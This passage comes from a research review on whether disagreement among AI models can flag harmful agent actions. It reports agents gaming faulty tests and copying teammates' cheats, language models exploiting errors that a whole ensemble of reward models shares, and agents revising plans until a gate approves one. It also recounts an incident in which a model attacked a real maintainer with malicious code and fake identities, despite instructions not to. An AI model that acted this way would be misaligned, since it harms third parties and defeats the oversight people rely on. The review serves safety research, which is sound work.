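To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two more rules directly on the new levels. The first, which had access to the screen, triggered help requests 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The second, which had access only to the agent's internal state, triggered them less often when the coin was visible (6.1%) than when it was not (13.4%). It had learned to trigger them near ledges, where the coin often was. The researchers concluded that the agent's internal state did not represent the coin. During training, running right always led to the coin, so the agent never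 needed to track it. This would explain why the agent's uncertainty was not useful, but the evidence is indirect, since the second rule might have missed information that was there.

Trinh and colleagues tested one agent's uncertainty and an anomaly detector, so their results don't directly show what an ensemble would do. Agents trained from different random starting weights might have disagreed near the coin. But none of them would have needed to track the coin in the training levels they shared, so they could all have run past it.

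*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark from the same group, compared ways of asking for help in 19 environments, including games and simulated robot tasks. Its first version again used a single agent's confidence and an anomaly detector, but no ensemble. No method was best in more than three environments, and random requests beat more elaborate methods in several. In 15 environments, rules trained on the test conditions did better with the raw observations than with only the agent's internal state or its action probabilities. So the problem of the missing coin probably extends beyond one game, since agents often fail to store the information that would show when they need help.

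### Agents that read each other's work

Models can also share an error after training if one of them makes a mistake and the others copy it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests had a wrong expected answer, so correct code failed it. Vaid told the agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents that worked alone tailored their code anyway 7% of the time, for instance by making it return the wrong answer for that one test.

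Other agents worked in teams and could open a record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

A disagreement gate would give almost the same reading for these two groups. Two randomly chosen agents differ in about 8% of cases if 4% of agents cheat, and in about 11% if 94% do. A gate would have a better chance of detecting the cheating while it was still spreading. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbours' code, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, even though no code was labelled as accepted. At 30%, two randomly chosen agents would differ in 42% of cases.

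Catching the first cheat only partly protected against later ones. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but they stayed in the record with their labels, and 34% of the agents that saw them cheated too. Warnings from honest agents helped more if they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record showed an unlabelled cheat, but 82% did if the cheat had already been accepted.

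Vaid did not test a gate, and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. About 80% of the agents ran on one model, gpt-5.6-luna. The results still suggest that a gate's members should vote before they read each other's verdicts, and that a record of previously approved actions can bias all of them at once. But withholding that record could leave the members with too little information, because the history that reveals a danger may also contain the bad precedent.

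### Searching for an error that every judge makes

The shared errors described so far arose by accident, but training can steer a model toward them. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. If the reward model overrates some kind of bad answer, training pushes the language model to produce more of it, which is called reward hacking. An ensemble of reward models seems a natural defence, because when one overrates an answer, the others may not.

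Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Their reward models had similar patterns of error, and the language model still learned to exploit the errors they all shared. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found something similar when several models judged solutions to school mathematics problems. The solutions became more accurate at first, but with longer training the judges' combined score kept rising while accuracy fell.

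*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains this with a decomposition similar to the ambiguity decomposition. An error that all the judges share can raise their average score without making them disagree, so a search for high scores can exploit it.

An agent that can retry is more likely to get a bad plan approved. Suppose that one bad plan in 1,000 would get past all five models in a gate. An agent that submits a single bad plan has a 0.1% chance of approval. If it can try 1,000 independent variations, the chance that at least one passes is 63%. A gate that works well on ordinary mistakes may therefore fail against an agent that is trained to get approval, or that revises its plan until the gate approves one.

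### Would more varied models solve the problem?

An obvious remedy is to choose models that differ more, and some evidence supports it. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models worked better together when their random starting points differed from the beginning of training rather than only in the final stage. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A gate that combined it with the OpenAI models that did cheat would have detected disagreement and could have called a human.

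McDonnell and colleagues tested the idea directly by replacing their nearest-neighbour model with a support vector machine, which separates the categories by drawing boundaries between them. They measured how closely the two models' errors were related, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the models are always wrong on the same cases:

| | Correlation of errors | Disagreement | Change in under-predictions |
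|---|---|---|---|
| Network records | 0.61 → 0.52 | 13.8% → 23.1% | 0.64 points lower |
| Hospital records | 0.28 → 0.70 | 45.0% → 21.4% | 3.1 points higher |

The same replacement made the pair more varied on one dataset and much less varied on the other. On the hospital records, the forest and the support vector machine apparently did poorly on the same patients, although they work differently. Choosing the pair because the methods looked different would have made the system more dangerous there.

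Even the improvement on the network records is hard to interpret. The system uses the more severe label whenever the models disagree, so almost any extra disagreement reduces under-predictions. A second model that assigned labels at random would do the same, but it would also make many labels too high. The share of exactly correct labels fell in this test from 79.4% to 72.9%. The researchers would have to compare the two pairs at the same rate of over-prediction to show that the new model contributed useful information. The hospital result has a similar weakness. The forest was right only 49% of the time, while predicting "no return" for every patient would have been right 60% of the time. Some of the nearest-neighbour model's helpful disagreement may have been noise.

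McDonnell and colleagues recommend measuring, before deployment, how often candidate models fail together and how often their disagreement leads to a safer answer. That is sensible, but it requires examples with known correct answers, including enough dangerous ones to estimate those rates. A disagreement gate was appealing largely because it could work without such examples. The measurements also may not apply to a different job. Vaid cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. A later model from Claude Opus 4.7's developer dissented in a different setting, so a designer can't choose a reliable dissenter by brand.

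## Does disagreement flag harmful actions by language-model agents?

A language-model agent acts by writing tool calls, which are text instructions, such as shell commands or payment requests, that software carries out. A gate can compare tool calls before any of them runs. But most published tests record only whether the agent completed its task, which is a poor guide to danger. An agent can fail without harming anyone, for example by giving up on a booking, or succeed by deleting files that somebody else needs.

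### What a gate can compare

A gate can compare several samples of one model's next tool call, several models' proposals for the next call, or several models' verdicts on one proposed call. Samples and proposals often differ for harmless reasons. For example, one model may read the error log first while another lists the files, and both may then make the same repair. Verdicts avoid this problem because every model judges the same call.

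If the gate compares samples or proposals, its software has to determine which calls count as the same. Suppose an agent has to clear a project's "build" folder, and five samples give these commands:

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| `rm -rf build` | Deletes the project's build folder |
| `rm -rf ./build` | The same |
| `rm -r -f build` | The same |
| `find build -delete` | The same |
| `rm -rf ~/build` | Deletes a folder called "build" in the user's home directory |

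All five commands differ as text, so their entropy is 2.3 bits, the maximum for five samples. Grouped by effect, they split four to one, and the entropy is only 0.7 bits. Measuring text similarity would be even more misleading, because the second and fifth commands differ by one character but delete different folders.

*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) describes a common remedy for ordinary text, which is to sample several answers, use a language model to group those with the same meaning, and calculate the entropy of the groups. Commands are harder to group because their effects depend on the state of the machine. If the agent is working in the home directory, all five commands delete the same folder. A gate could run each command in a disposable copy of the system and compare which files disappear, but that takes more work than comparing text.

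### Predicting failed tasks

*GraphACM* (2026), the closest thing to a test of disagreement in agents, measures how consistent an agent's actions are across ten complete attempts at the same task. Over three collections of simulated tasks and three models, this consistency predicted success with an average AUROC of 0.811, compared with 0.769 for the models' own stated confidence and 0.729 for the best earlier measure of consistency.

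The labels recorded whether agents failed a task, not whether they caused harm. Each label covered all ten attempts at a task, and the task counted as a success if at least half of them succeeded. The result therefore shows that agents act less consistently on tasks they usually fail. It doesn't show that disagreement can identify which attempt will fail or which action will cause the failure.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) proposes comparing attempts at the same task by the same model, to separate a score's ability to detect hard tasks from its ability to detect failing attempts. Suppose an agent succeeds in nine of ten attempts at an easy task and one of ten at a hard task, and a warning score is high for every attempt at the hard task and low for every attempt at the easy one. The AUROC is 0.90 over all pairs of a failed and a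 successful attempt but 0.5 within each task, so the score doesn't help decide which attempt at a task to stop.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested simpler signals during the attempts. At every step, each agent stated its confidence in the current action and estimated the chance that the whole task would succeed. The researchers also kept a running product of the action confidences. As a baseline, they predicted success only from the number of steps taken so far.

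One set of tasks, HotpotQA, consists of questions that require facts from several articles. An attempt failed if the answer was wrong or the agent gave none within six steps. The other, ALFWorld, consists of household chores in a text simulation, with a limit of 50 steps. These are the AUROCs for predicting success:

| Agent and tasks | Stated chance of success | Product of action confidences | Number of steps so far |
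|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.591 | 0.630 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.533 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 0.293 | 0.662 | 0.768 |

On the household tasks, counting steps predicted failure at least as well as anything the agents reported about themselves. As in the robot tests, failed attempts last longer, so a late step usually belongs to a failing attempt. Llama's stated chance of success tended to be higher in attempts that failed. But counting steps was no better than guessing when Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, answered the HotpotQA questions (AUROC 0.495), and both confidence signals ranked those attempts better.

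Lin and colleagues also adjusted Llama's stated chances of success to match how often it succeeded. Because the adjusted forecasts were nearly the same at every step, they had almost perfect calibration but an AUROC of 0.498, about the same as random guessing. Good calibration therefore doesn't ensure that a gate can use a forecast to choose which attempts to stop.

The household simulation includes a planner that calculates the shortest way to finish from any position, so the researchers could find the first step in each attempt that left the agent further from the goal. The agents' confidence in that mistaken step still averaged about 85%. For both Qwen and Llama, fewer than one in ten attempts with a mistake succeeded. In about 60% of these attempts, the agent later got back to where it had been, but it had often used up too many steps. Mistakes outside a simulation can be worse because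 some, such as deleting a database, can't always be undone.

Lin and colleagues left out methods that compare several samples, so their results concern self-reported confidence rather than disagreement. The results also provide little evidence about harm, because the researchers used task failure as the label throughout.

*From Sequence to Structure* (2026) also reports scores well below chance. The probability a model assigned to its own output predicted success with an AUROC of 0.205 on airline tasks and 0.301 on retail tasks, so attempts with more probable text tended to fail more often. Length may be part of the reason, because longer text has a lower total probability and some tasks take many steps. The samples may also have been small, since random scores got 0.441 and 0.472 rather than close to 0.5.

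### Handing uncertain actions to a larger model

In ReDAct, a small model proposes each action, and a larger model chooses the action instead if the small model's uncertainty exceeds a threshold. ReDAct calculates this uncertainty from the probabilities of the words in the proposed action, so it doesn't compare several models or samples. But like a check based on disagreement, it escalates single actions before they happen.

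To choose an uncertainty measure, Piatrashyn and colleagues recorded 100 attempts at household tasks and had GPT-5.2 label each of the 2,411 steps as correct or incorrect. Three measures calculated from the action text separated correct from incorrect steps with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71. The same measures did worse when calculated from the reasoning before each action.

These labels mark errors, many of which were harmless. A step could count as incorrect because the agent returned to a room it had already searched. In MiniGrid, the other simulation, an agent can step into lava and end the attempt at once. A gate meant to stop dangerous actions would have to treat these two mistakes very differently, but word probabilities are not designed to distinguish them.

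The gate passed about 15% of decisions to the larger model, and the small model then did about as well as the larger model working alone. The comparison with random escalation is more revealing:

| Setting | Success rate |
|---|---|
| **Household tasks** | |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 78.3% |
| Small model, with GPT-5.2 at random steps | 77.0% |
| Small model, with GPT-5.2 at uncertain steps | 80.8% |
| **MiniGrid** | |
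| Small model alone | 85.5% |
| Small model, with GPT-5.2 at random steps | 93.0% |
| Small model, with GPT-5.2 at uncertain steps | 95.0% |

The small model is Qwen3-80B, and its uncertain steps are those where the words of the action had the lowest average probability. In MiniGrid, handing random steps to a better model gave 7.5 of the 9.5 points of improvement, so choosing the uncertain steps added only 2 points. That addition is uncertain because the margins of error are about one to three points.

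Piatrashyn and colleagues set the threshold based on how often they wanted to call the larger model. This sensibly controls cost, but it fixes the number of escalations regardless of how dangerous the work is. The larger model can also make the same mistake as the small one, since errors are often correlated even between models from different companies.

### Why predicting failure doesn't make help effective

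A warning is useful only if somebody can act on it. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *From Uncertainty to Action*. They recorded 1,864 attempts by two agents at three kinds of simulated task. For each step except the last, they replayed the attempt up to that step, inserted a message, and let the agent continue to the end. The message could be the agent's own reflection, a critic's comments, an action chosen by a stronger model, or advice based on earlier failures. This produced about 82,000 alternative endings to compare with the originals.

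On AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps, a classifier using 14 uncertainty measures distinguished failed attempts from successful ones with an AUROC of up to 0.73. But the measures that best detected failure were not the best at showing where help would work. The two rankings of the measures were almost unrelated for one agent (a correlation of −0.12) and partly reversed for the other (−0.41).

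One reason is that a risk score doesn't distinguish failures that can be prevented from those that can't. Lin and colleagues give the example of two attempts with the same risk of failure, where a quick question to the user would rescue one but nothing would rescue the other.

The timing of mistakes is another reason. In attempts that help could rescue, the first step that a judge labelled as wrong was usually in the last third, while help worked best in the middle. Help messages sent at steps judged wrong improved the results less than those sent at steps judged right. Within a failed attempt, no uncertainty measure ranked the steps well by how much they benefited from help. The best measure had a median correlation of 0.15 with that benefit.

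Interference can also cause failures. When the researchers inserted a message at a random step of a successful AppWorld attempt, up to 14% of one agent's successes and up to 32% of the other's turned into failures, depending on the type of message. Some of those attempts might have failed when replayed even without the message, because agents choose their words partly at random.

When Li, Duan and colleagues applied ReDAct's rule for choosing steps to completed AppWorld attempts, the success rate rose from 69.0% to 69.3% for one agent and from 65.5% to 66.0% for the other. Their own method, which learns from the measured effects of help and limits how often it disturbs successful attempts, reached 73.4% and 66.5%. It added an average of 7.8 percentage points across all the tasks. Training it requires the outcomes of thousands of replays, which a developer can collect in a simulator but not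 on a live system.

The study defines "harm" as a lower task score, so its label is also task failure, which limits what it implies for a safety gate. If a gate blocks the deletion of a database, the database survives whether or not the agent can still finish its task, so it matters less that the agent can't recover from some failures. Timing is still a problem, because the classifier used measurements from the whole attempt, while a gate has to stop a particular action before it runs. Li, Duan and colleagues also left out measures that compare several samples, so disagreement itself might be better at locating the right step.

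### Disagreement about contested cases

Models can also disagree because people do. In *When AI Agents Disagree Like Humans*, an ICLR 2026 workshop poster, Wawer and Chudziak had five agents decide whether to remove or keep each of 600 social media posts. All five used the same model, DeepSeek-V3, but their instructions emphasised different values, such as preventing harm, free expression or legal standards. People had already rated how hateful each post was, and the researchers used the spread of those ratings to measure human disagreement.

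The average spread was about 0.77 for posts where the agents disagreed and 0.40 where they agreed. Wawer and Chudziak expected the most contested posts to be those where the agents reasoned similarly but reached different verdicts. These posts did have a higher average spread (0.81, compared with 0.76 where the reasoning also differed), but the difference was not statistically significant.

Disagreement was much less useful for deciding which posts to send to a human. The agents split on 74% of the posts. A rule based on divergence alone found 92% of the contested posts, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.50. Together, these figures imply that about 34% of the posts it flagged were contested. The researchers chose the sample so that a third of the posts had high human disagreement. If those were the posts that counted as contested, choosing posts at random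 would have been almost as precise.

The label in this study was human disagreement, which differs from harm, error and novelty. A post that openly calls for murder is harmful, and all five agents would probably vote to remove it. A sarcastic post about politicians may divide both people and agents while harming nobody. People can also disagree about an agent's actions, such as whether it should report a customer to the police. There are good reasons to ask a human about such cases, but they concern fairness or legitimacy as much as safety. A gate that escalates these cases will send reviewers many that they can't settle either.

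Models that judge safety also disagree more about some subjects than others. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that they recognise explicit violence better than bad advice in regulated fields such as finance, and that their disagreement varies with the safety criterion. A single disagreement threshold could therefore be strict for one kind of harm and lax for another.

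*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) used three models to vote on whether other models' answers had refused or complied with a request. The three were unanimous less often on open-ended questions about safety and hacking than on multiple-choice tests. When an outside judge checked the majority verdicts, most of its disagreements with them were on cases where the three had split. Split votes therefore suggested that the verdict was doubtful. Both papers study the text models write rather than the actions agents take.

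### Tests against harmful actions

Studies that compare disagreement with labels of harmful actions appear to be rare, and none of the agent studies above does so. IRIS, the materials-science system, comes closest. Its test counts harmful fixes at different thresholds for how many of ten repeats must agree, but it covers only 53 cases from one kind of work.

Existing benchmarks of agent safety could supply the missing labels. *OpenAgentSafety* (2025) compared human annotators' labels of agents' behaviour with those of language models acting as judges. The model judges often missed unsafe behaviour that an agent didn't put into words, as when it made the tool calls to fulfil an unsafe request without commenting on the request. The judges also mistook failed logins and tool errors for failed tasks.

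These results measure the accuracy of single judges, but they suggest how a gate could fail. If all its models give more weight to what an agent writes than to what its tool calls do, they will agree that a harmful action is safe when the agent's text doesn't reveal the harm. If researchers also used a language model to label harm when testing the gate, the labels would share some of the gate's errors, and an action that every model wrongly considers safe would count as a correct approval. Human labels, or programs that check which files and accounts have changed, would avoid this.

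A useful test would collect proposed actions from such a benchmark, including similar harmful and safe actions from the same tasks, and have the models vote on them before any were run. It would need to score familiar and unfamiliar actions separately, and also score each task separately to remove the effect of task difficulty.

### When a model calls an action harmful and takes it anyway

All the tests so far concern mistakes. In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) discovered that agents had done something closer to deliberate harm during a test of their hacking skills. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute found 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, in 10 of 122 attempts. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test and created fake identities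 to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the worst case in a simulation, starting just before the model submitted the code, when it was working from a summary of its earlier steps. The researchers added up to 16 clarifications to the summary, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

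With about four clarifications, most of Mythos 5's answers stated that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the test. But when it continued the task, it kept attacking in all 25 replays, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section instructing it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

A gate that sampled the model's next action at this point would have detected almost no disagreement, because all the samples would have continued the attack. Attempts that started from the beginning did vary. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 attempts, so about a third of randomly chosen pairs of attempts would differ in whether they included such actions. Once a harmful plan is in the agent's history, every sample starts from that plan, so disagreement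 can disappear before the most dangerous step.

Asking the model about harm would have worked better, at least if it had enough facts. Five other models, including GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 5, also often continued the attack in circumstances where they said it would harm real people. In 43% to 89% of the attacks, depending on the model, the model never considered real-world harm in its written reasoning. A direct question makes the model consider harm, which it may ignore while working on the task.

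Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, found a similar gap in three smaller models and looked for its cause. They presented the same workplace scenarios both as a question about whether to allow or block an action and as a choice of the next tool call. In some cases, a model correctly answered "block" but still preferred the blocked action when choosing the next tool call.

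Information about safety was still present when the model chose an action. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal state during the first task could distinguish allowed from forbidden actions during the second, with a best AUROC of 0.76 to 0.88 depending on the model. The researchers then altered the internal state in the direction that pushed the verdict towards "block". At the standard strength, this affected the choice of action only 1% to 4% as much as pushing the choice directly, so the processes that produced the verdict and the choice were largely separate.

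This is a reason to ask a model whether an action is harmful and to have a gate outside the agent enforce the answer. A model that judges an action harmful may not stop or alert a human on its own, and training it to give better verdicts may not change what it does. However, Chen and colleagues defined safety as following the scenario's stated rules, so their labels record policy breaches rather than danger.

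The experiments also show ways polling on harm can fail. With fewer than about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually gave the wrong answer about the harm as well. The exact question mattered too. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether an attack would harm a real person, only three models showed a clear gap between answers and actions. Every replay involved a harmful plan, so a model that always answered "harmful" would have done just as well, and the results don't show how often the models would call a safe action harmful.

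Using several models would have helped with the missing facts, since most of the others consistently answered that the attack would harm a real person. But their answers would have been nearly unanimous, so a gate would have had to act on the answers themselves rather than on disagreement among them.

The models in the gate also need the evidence itself, not only the agent's account of it. Mythos 5's original summary used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people, and the researchers replaced these before running their experiments. If a gate had passed on the original summary, all its models would have received the same false premise. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 gave many invalid reasons to believe that the maintainer was simulated. It often treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as proof, although many human programmers keep such files. It also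 gave the wrong answer more often as the task went on, so a gate should put the question to a model that hasn't been doing the work. According to the report, one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed similar behaviour in another incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified.

Comparing the next actions of different models could still be worthwhile. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 similar simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while the other six did so in 8% or fewer, so a mixed group would often have contained a model that acted differently. But the models held back for different reasons. Opus 5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, while GPT-5.5, which never delivered any code, mostly reasoned that practical obstacles stood in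 the way. GPT-5.5 might therefore stop dissenting once the attack became easier. Anthropic's newer models also suspected more often that they were taking a safety test, so they might dissent less in real use.

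## Can escalation on disagreement be proved to prevent catastrophe?

Escalation on disagreement can be proved to prevent catastrophe, but only under strong assumptions. Theorists have designed learners that defer to a person when their hypotheses disagree, and have proved that these learners avoid harm, or at least seldom do much worse than that person. The proofs assume that the correct hypothesis is among the learner's hypotheses. A related proof, for learners that defer in unfamiliar situations, assumes that an action shown to be safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones.

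### Answer correctly or ask

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a learner that is not allowed to guess. For each input, it either answers or replies "I don't know", and it sees the correct answer only after an "I don't know". One wrong answer makes the run a failure. The number of "I don't know" replies must also be limited, so the learner can't refuse forever. An adversary may choose the inputs, so a distribution shift can't break the guarantee.

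The simplest such learner keeps every hypothesis that fits all the answers it has seen. If those hypotheses all agree about a new input, it gives their shared answer. Otherwise it asks for the correct answer and discards the hypotheses that were wrong. This is a disagreement gate with a threshold of zero. The learner never discards the correct hypothesis, so a unanimous answer is always right. Each question removes at least one hypothesis, so a learner that starts with 100 of them asks at most 99 times.

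Suppose an agent clears folders from a server and has three hypotheses about when deletion is safe. A is "when the folder has a temporary name", B is "when nobody has changed it for a month", and C is "when no live program reads it". Every folder here has a temporary name:

| Folder | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: unchanged for a year, no program reads it | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| 2: changed today, no program reads it | Safe | Harmful | Safe |
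| 3: unchanged for a year, a live program reads it | Safe | Safe | Harmful |

Suppose C is correct. All three hypotheses allow the agent to delete folder 1, so it does. They disagree about folder 2, so the agent asks a human, who says deletion is safe, and the agent discards B. A and C disagree about folder 3, so the agent asks again, learns that deletion would break a program, and discards A. Only C is left, so the agent no longer needs to ask.

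Without C, A and B both rate folder 3 as safe, so the agent deletes it without asking, and the program breaks. The agent's questions can't reveal that the true hypothesis is missing, because it asks only when its hypotheses disagree. If the answer is yes or no, at least one hypothesis must match it and survive. After the question about folder 2, only A is left, so the agent never asks again.

Li, Littman and Walsh leave open the problem of what happens when the true hypothesis is missing from the set. Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, extend the theory to hypotheses that only approximate the truth, and find that learning can become much slower even on simple problems. Their extension allows for approximation errors, but A and B are not even approximately right about folder 3.

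When the hypotheses include the true one, an agent that asks only when they disagree can avoid asking about some new inputs. In one of Li, Littman and Walsh's examples, an agent learns the cost of roads. Three numbers describe each road, and the cost is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. The agent has found that a road described by (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and one described by (1, 0, 0) costs 1. It has never used a road described by (0, 1, 1), but that road must cost 3 − 1 = 2 whatever the weights are. Every remaining hypothesis therefore agrees, and the agent has no need to ask, though a novelty detector might have raised an alarm.

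The number of questions needed depends on the hypotheses. In another example, a bar owner wants to predict fights. One customer starts them, and another prevents them whenever both are present. With ten customers there are 1,024 possible groups but only 90 ways to assign the two roles, so the owner needs at most 89 questions. Other problems can require far more. Suppose an action is safe only if certain conditions all hold, and the learner doesn't know which of 20 candidates those conditions are. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) calls the demand for certainty "excessively strong" for rules of this kind, because the learner may need 2ⁿ − 1 examples, which is more than a million for *n* = 20.

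A learner that is allowed to guess does much better on the same problem. If it predicts "not safe" whenever it is unsure, it makes at most 21 mistakes, provided somebody corrects each one. These mistakes only block safe actions and never allow harmful ones. A learner that must be certain does worse because it has to avoid every error, as if each were a catastrophe.

### Acting only where all plausible models would act

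Real mentors don't follow fixed rules, so a learner can't discard a hypothesis after one surprising answer. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) weigh hypotheses by probability instead. Their imitator starts with a list of models of how a human mentor chooses actions and gives each a prior weight, which is its plausibility before any data. Whenever the mentor acts, models that gave that action a high probability gain weight and the others lose it.

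At each step, the imitator ranks the models by weight. It keeps a model if its weight is at least a fraction *α* of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. A smaller *α* keeps more models. For each action, the imitator then takes the lowest probability that any kept model gives it, acts with those probabilities, and uses whatever probability is left over to ask the mentor. Suppose it has kept three models of what the mentor would do with an old folder:

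| | Archive | Delete | Leave alone | Ask the mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% | |
| Model 2 | 50% | 20% | 30% | |
| Model 3 | 70% | 0% | 30% | |
| **Imitator** | 50% | 0% | 10% | 40% |

One plausible model assigns deletion zero probability, so the imitator never chooses to delete the folder. This caution doesn't require a definition of harm.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the imitator asks the mentor less often over time, although it may never stop asking entirely. Their main safety theorem covers any bad event that the mentor would be unlikely to cause in the first *t* steps. It bounds the probability that, when the imitator acts instead, the event happens and the true model of the mentor is always among those the imitator keeps. This bound approaches zero as the event's probability under the mentor approaches zero. The true model is always kept with probability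 at least 1 − *α*/*w*, where *w* is its prior weight.

The theorem allows the environment to be random, to change over time and never to restart, so it covers irreversible mistakes. But it requires that the mentor's real behaviour exactly match one of the models on the list, that *α* be smaller than *w*, and that the same action have the same effects whether the mentor or the imitator chose it. Cohen and colleagues concede that exact matching is often infeasible, because a computer model of a person will always be slightly wrong. They also can't offer general advice on estimating *w*, which a designer needs in order to choose *α*.

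The limit is extremely loose. In a very easy case, with two actions, ten steps, a true model that starts with half the prior weight, and *α* = 0.05, the limit is below 100% only if the mentor's own probability of causing the event is less than about 1 in 10¹⁹⁹. Even then, there is up to a 10% chance that the imitator drops the true model at some point, in which case the limit doesn't apply. The theorem shows that such a guarantee is possible in principle, but it gives no useful number for a real gate.

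The imitator can do much better than its guarantee requires. Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three clients, and gave the imitator about half a million possible models of her choices. A client would leave if the recommendations stopped looking like the agent's. In 20 runs of about 12,000 requests each, the imitator asked the agent to choose about 487 times on average, and no client left. Her true behaviour was one of the possible models, so the simulation doesn't test what happens when it is missing.

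The guarantee also depends on what the mentor would do. Grigorev looked at the command that deleted his database and let it run, so an agent that imitated him perfectly could have deleted it too.

### Listening to the most worried hypothesis

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, apply a similar idea to predictions of harm. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories of the world, all equally consistent with the data. One member is right, but no one knows which. If the members vote on whether an action is harmful, the majority may overrule that member. But if the committee acts on the highest estimated probability of harm, it can't underestimate the true probability, because the highest estimate is at least as high as the correct member's.

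Real theories are not equally plausible, so Bengio and colleagues keep only those that pass the same weight test as in the imitator. They prove that, with a probability of at least 1 − *δ*, the following holds for every action at every time:

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm given by any kept theory

The condition is that *α* is smaller than *δ* times the prior weight of the true theory. A gate can then block every action whose highest estimate exceeds a chosen limit.

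This differs from measuring disagreement, as these three sets of estimates show:

| Estimates of harm from four plausible theories | Mean | Standard deviation | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 2%, 2%, 2% | 2% | 0 | 2% |
| 30%, 30%, 30%, 30% | 30% | 0 | 30% |
| 1%, 1%, 1%, 37% | 10% | 16 points | 37% |

As in the steering example, spread alone can't distinguish the first two actions. A gate that blocks actions with a mean estimate above 20% stops the second action but allows the third. A gate that applies the same limit to the highest estimate stops both. Disagreement still matters when the gate uses the highest estimate, because a single dissenting theory can block an action, but only if it predicts harm.

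The rule can also protect the record of what was harmful. Suppose one theory predicts harm, and another predicts only whether somebody will record it. As long as the recording works, no data can distinguish them, so with a small enough *α* the gate is likely to keep both. If the true theory counts tampering with the record as harm, the gate can block the first attempt to tamper.

Bengio and colleagues tested the rule in a gambling game. An agent chose among ten actions up to 25 times, and a hidden list of ten zeros and ones determined the average reward of each action. Each of the 1,024 possible lists was a theory, so the true theory was always included. Any reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game, so pursuing reward conflicted with safety.

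With a very small *α*, explosions were rare, but the gate rejected almost every action and the agent earned little. With *α* close to 1, the gate rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. At values in between, the gate did about as well as one that used the average estimate weighted by plausibility. All the theories started with equal weight, so for 95% confidence the proof requires an *α* below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. Only very cautious settings are therefore provably safe, even in a game where every assumption about the list of theories holds.

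Limiting the risk of each action also doesn't limit the total risk. When the gate used the true probabilities and allowed risks of up to 10%, explosions were still common. An agent that takes 25 actions with a 10% risk each has a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

Bengio and colleagues list several obstacles to using the rule in practice. Some theories might fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. A neural network would have to approximate the weight given to each theory and the search for a theory that predicts harm, and its errors could break the guarantee. An agent might also learn to find actions whose danger the network underestimates. Finally, the rule needs data about harm, which the researchers leave to future work.

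### Why asking about the unfamiliar can be enough

A gate that detects only novelty has its own theoretical defence. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that faces *T* situations in a row. In each one, it either acts or asks a mentor, who demonstrates an action. The agent's score at each step, which it never sees, is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step. The product of these scores is its chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. The aim is for this chance to approach the mentor's as *T* grows, while the share of steps on which the agent asks for help approaches zero.

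The central assumption is local generalization. Write *μ*(*x*, *a*) for the probability of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action *a* in situation *x*, and *m*(*x*) for the mentor's action there. For any two situations *x* and *x′*,

|*μ*(*x*, *m*(*x*)) − *μ*(*x*, *m*(*x′*))| ≤ *L* × distance between *x* and *x′*

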